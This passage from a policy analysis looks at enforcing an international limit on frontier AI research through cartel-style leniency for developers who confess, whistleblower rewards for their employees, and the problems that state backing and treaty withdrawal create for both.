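Criminal law might prevent more breaches than it reveals. Scher guesses that a ban would cut frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, a figure he calls speculative. He also suggests that five or more employees from different divisions should regularly sign a statement that their company is doing no banned research. American law makes chief executives certify their company's accounts, with criminal penalties for false statements. A similar rule would give each signatory in an AI company a personal reason to ask questions, but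 Scher expects it to fail against a highly competent cheat.

### A promise that prosecutors and courts must keep

Confessing protected cartel members only partly. Rhône-Poulenc had immunity in Washington but pleaded guilty in Canada, and its customers could still sue. Each authority's promise was still valuable because that authority also controlled the fine. An international AI body would be promising that national prosecutors would not bring charges, which it could not guarantee unless every member state wrote the promise into its own law.

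Even a small doubt about immunity might keep a developer from confessing. Suppose the penalty is 10,000, the risk of exposure is 30 percent, and staying silent earns the developer 2,000. The expected penalty is 3,000, so silence means an expected net loss of 1,000, and a developer sure of immunity should confess. But if it sees more than a 10 percent chance that some prosecutor will ignore the promise of immunity and impose the full penalty, its expected loss from confessing is greater than 1,000, and it should stay silent.

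Civil claims also make it less certain that developers would confess. Felstead points out that American courts ordinarily condemn agreements among competitors to limit output, and that a pause among AI developers might look like one. Developers could face triple damages, and state attorneys general could sue even if federal authorities decided not to prosecute. A developer that confessed to breaking such a pause would also be admitting that it had joined one. According to Felstead, a law requiring developers to stop would largely remove this problem, and a treaty put into national law could do the same.

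### A home state that does not back the breach

The governments of France, Germany, Japan and South Korea did not order their companies to join the five cartels, but a government might want its AI developers to break the rules. Beri and Baker note that states, like firms, could benefit greatly from breaking a rule if doing so gives them an advantage in AI.

If a state orders the breach, the firm would gain almost nothing from leniency. The state would control the prosecutors who could charge the firm, and it could make confessing a crime. American law already treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret by default, and a government could treat AI research the same way. Under the draft treaty, the United States or China could also veto an inspection on its own territory. A state might also tell the firm to confess to acting alone, to hide the state's role.

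The state could also leave the agreement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons let either side withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 on similar grounds. A developer's immunity could therefore disappear within months of its confession. Individual employees would be the most likely source of evidence. Besides asylum, Scher and Thiergart propose interviewing them in neutral places and giving them reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance.

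### How strong is the case for confession?

Leniency has the best prospects when a private company commits a large breach. Few developers can train the most capable models, so inspectors would know whom to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. These people can move to competitors and take what they know with them, and Beri and Baker describe the industry as tight-knit. Some have already spoken out. In 2024, current and former employees of frontier developers signed an open letter calling for a right to warn about advanced AI, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

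Such a company would also depend on foreign customers and on a supply chain that a handful of firms control. If the United States and the EU agreed to cut off an offender, the penalty could exceed any cartel fine. A developer that learned an employee was talking to inspectors might then confess for the same reasons cartel members do, even if it had no partner that might confess first.

One argument against expecting developers to confess is that they may have more to gain from secrecy than cartels do. A cartel earns a higher price for some years, while a developer might believe that a secret lead would let it dominate the whole industry. If it valued that lead at $50 billion and saw a 30 percent risk of being penalized, the penalty would have to exceed $167 billion to outweigh the gain. A company cannot lose more than it is worth, so for some developers no penalty would be large enough. A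 government that expected a military advantage might care even less about money.

No international enforcer has a record that a developer could use to judge its promises. An AI body would begin with untested promises and small penalties, like the first American leniency program, which few firms used. Breaches may also become easier to hide. Baker and colleagues expect better chips and methods to reduce the resources a violation needs, and Scher expects AI systems to take over much of the research. Fewer people would then know about a breach and be able to report it.

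The arguments against expecting a confession look stronger for small research projects and for any project a government supports. For a large private training run, whether the developer would confess depends on whether states would really withhold chips and market access from a company they might prefer to protect. The cartel cases offer little guidance on this, because the United States and the EU lost almost nothing by fining foreign price-fixers.

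### A body with its own penalties

The European Commission is the nearest existing model for such a body. It both promises immunity and sets the fine, so a firm that confesses has to trust only one authority about the fine. An international AI body with the same powers could publish fixed terms and build a record of keeping them.

States would have to give up a great deal of control to create such a body. The draft treaty does not let its technical body fine anyone, but the body's control over AI chip transfers might be a substitute. It must approve every planned transfer, with at least 14 days' notice, so it could refuse to approve deliveries to an offender. It could also promise a confessing developer that deliveries would continue once the developer had given up the illegal model. But the United States and China could each veto the body's decisions, so the threat and the promise would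 both be weak for a developer that either country favoured.

### A body that passes cases to national enforcers

This design is closer to the draft treaty, under which states punish their own firms. It requires less of governments, and it could use existing powers such as the AI Act's fines and American export controls.

A confessing developer would have to trust every government that received its evidence. If five states could prosecute and each had an independent 3 percent chance of breaking its promise of leniency, the chance that at least one would do so is 14 percent. In the earlier example, a developer should stay silent if that chance is above 10 percent. This comparison somewhat overstates the risk, because one state might impose only part of the full penalty. But the Andean Community showed that the danger is real when it fined cartel members using a confession made in Ecuador.

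The treaty could reduce the risk by requiring states to honour immunity and barring any that refused from using the confession. It could also let a single filing hold the developer's place in the queue for immunity in every state, as the OECD has proposed for cartels. A home state protecting its developer could still decline to act on the case, which would leave the developer little reason to confess.

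### Rewards for employees

Paying employees to blow the whistle does not depend on the company's willingness to confess, and it could also overcome some obstacles to disclosure. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) names trade secrecy and copyright among these obstacles and suggests whistleblowing as a possible answer.

Beri and Baker provide the most direct evidence on how an AI whistleblower office might work. They drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. At least 90 percent of the whistleblowers were employees of the organisation they reported, and between 20 and 33 percent had been complicit in the wrongdoing. An office that excluded everyone who was complicit would therefore lose some useful witnesses.

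At least 87 percent seemed to have a moral motive. Money played a part in 27 percent of cases, although only four people had used legal procedures that could have paid them a reward. Between 57 and 67 percent suffered retaliation, and at least 13 percent received death threats. Beri and Baker recommend rewards, anonymous reporting, protection from employers, and visas for informants abroad.

All 30 people succeeded in exposing wrongdoing, and most of the cases were American. The sample is therefore weak evidence about people who stayed silent, or about how staff in a secret government laboratory would behave. An office would also need enough people to sort good tips from bad. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, received nearly 25,000 tips in fiscal year 2024 and rewarded 47 whistleblowers.

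Beri and Baker start from the 10 to 30 percent of penalties that American financial regulators pay whistleblowers, and suggest a higher share for AI unless the penalties are very large. On the $300 million fine in the example, 10 to 30 percent would be $30–90 million, which may not be enough for the most valuable witnesses. Sam Altman has claimed that Meta offered several OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million, and a researcher who reports an employer may give up a career with pay on that scale.

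Rewarding employees who report breaches could also make companies more willing to confess. Suppose 20 employees know of a breach, each has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it, and inspectors have a 15 percent chance of finding it themselves. The total risk of exposure is 43 percent, so the penalty must exceed about 4,600 for the company to be better off confessing. If rewards raised each employee's chance of reporting to 5 percent, the total risk would rise to 70 percent and the penalty needed would fall to about 2,900.

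If the main penalty were the loss of chips or markets, there would be no fine from which to pay the rewards, so the money would have to come from the international body's budget. Under the draft treaty, only the United States and China would fund that budget at first, so each would be helping to pay its own citizens to report its secret projects.
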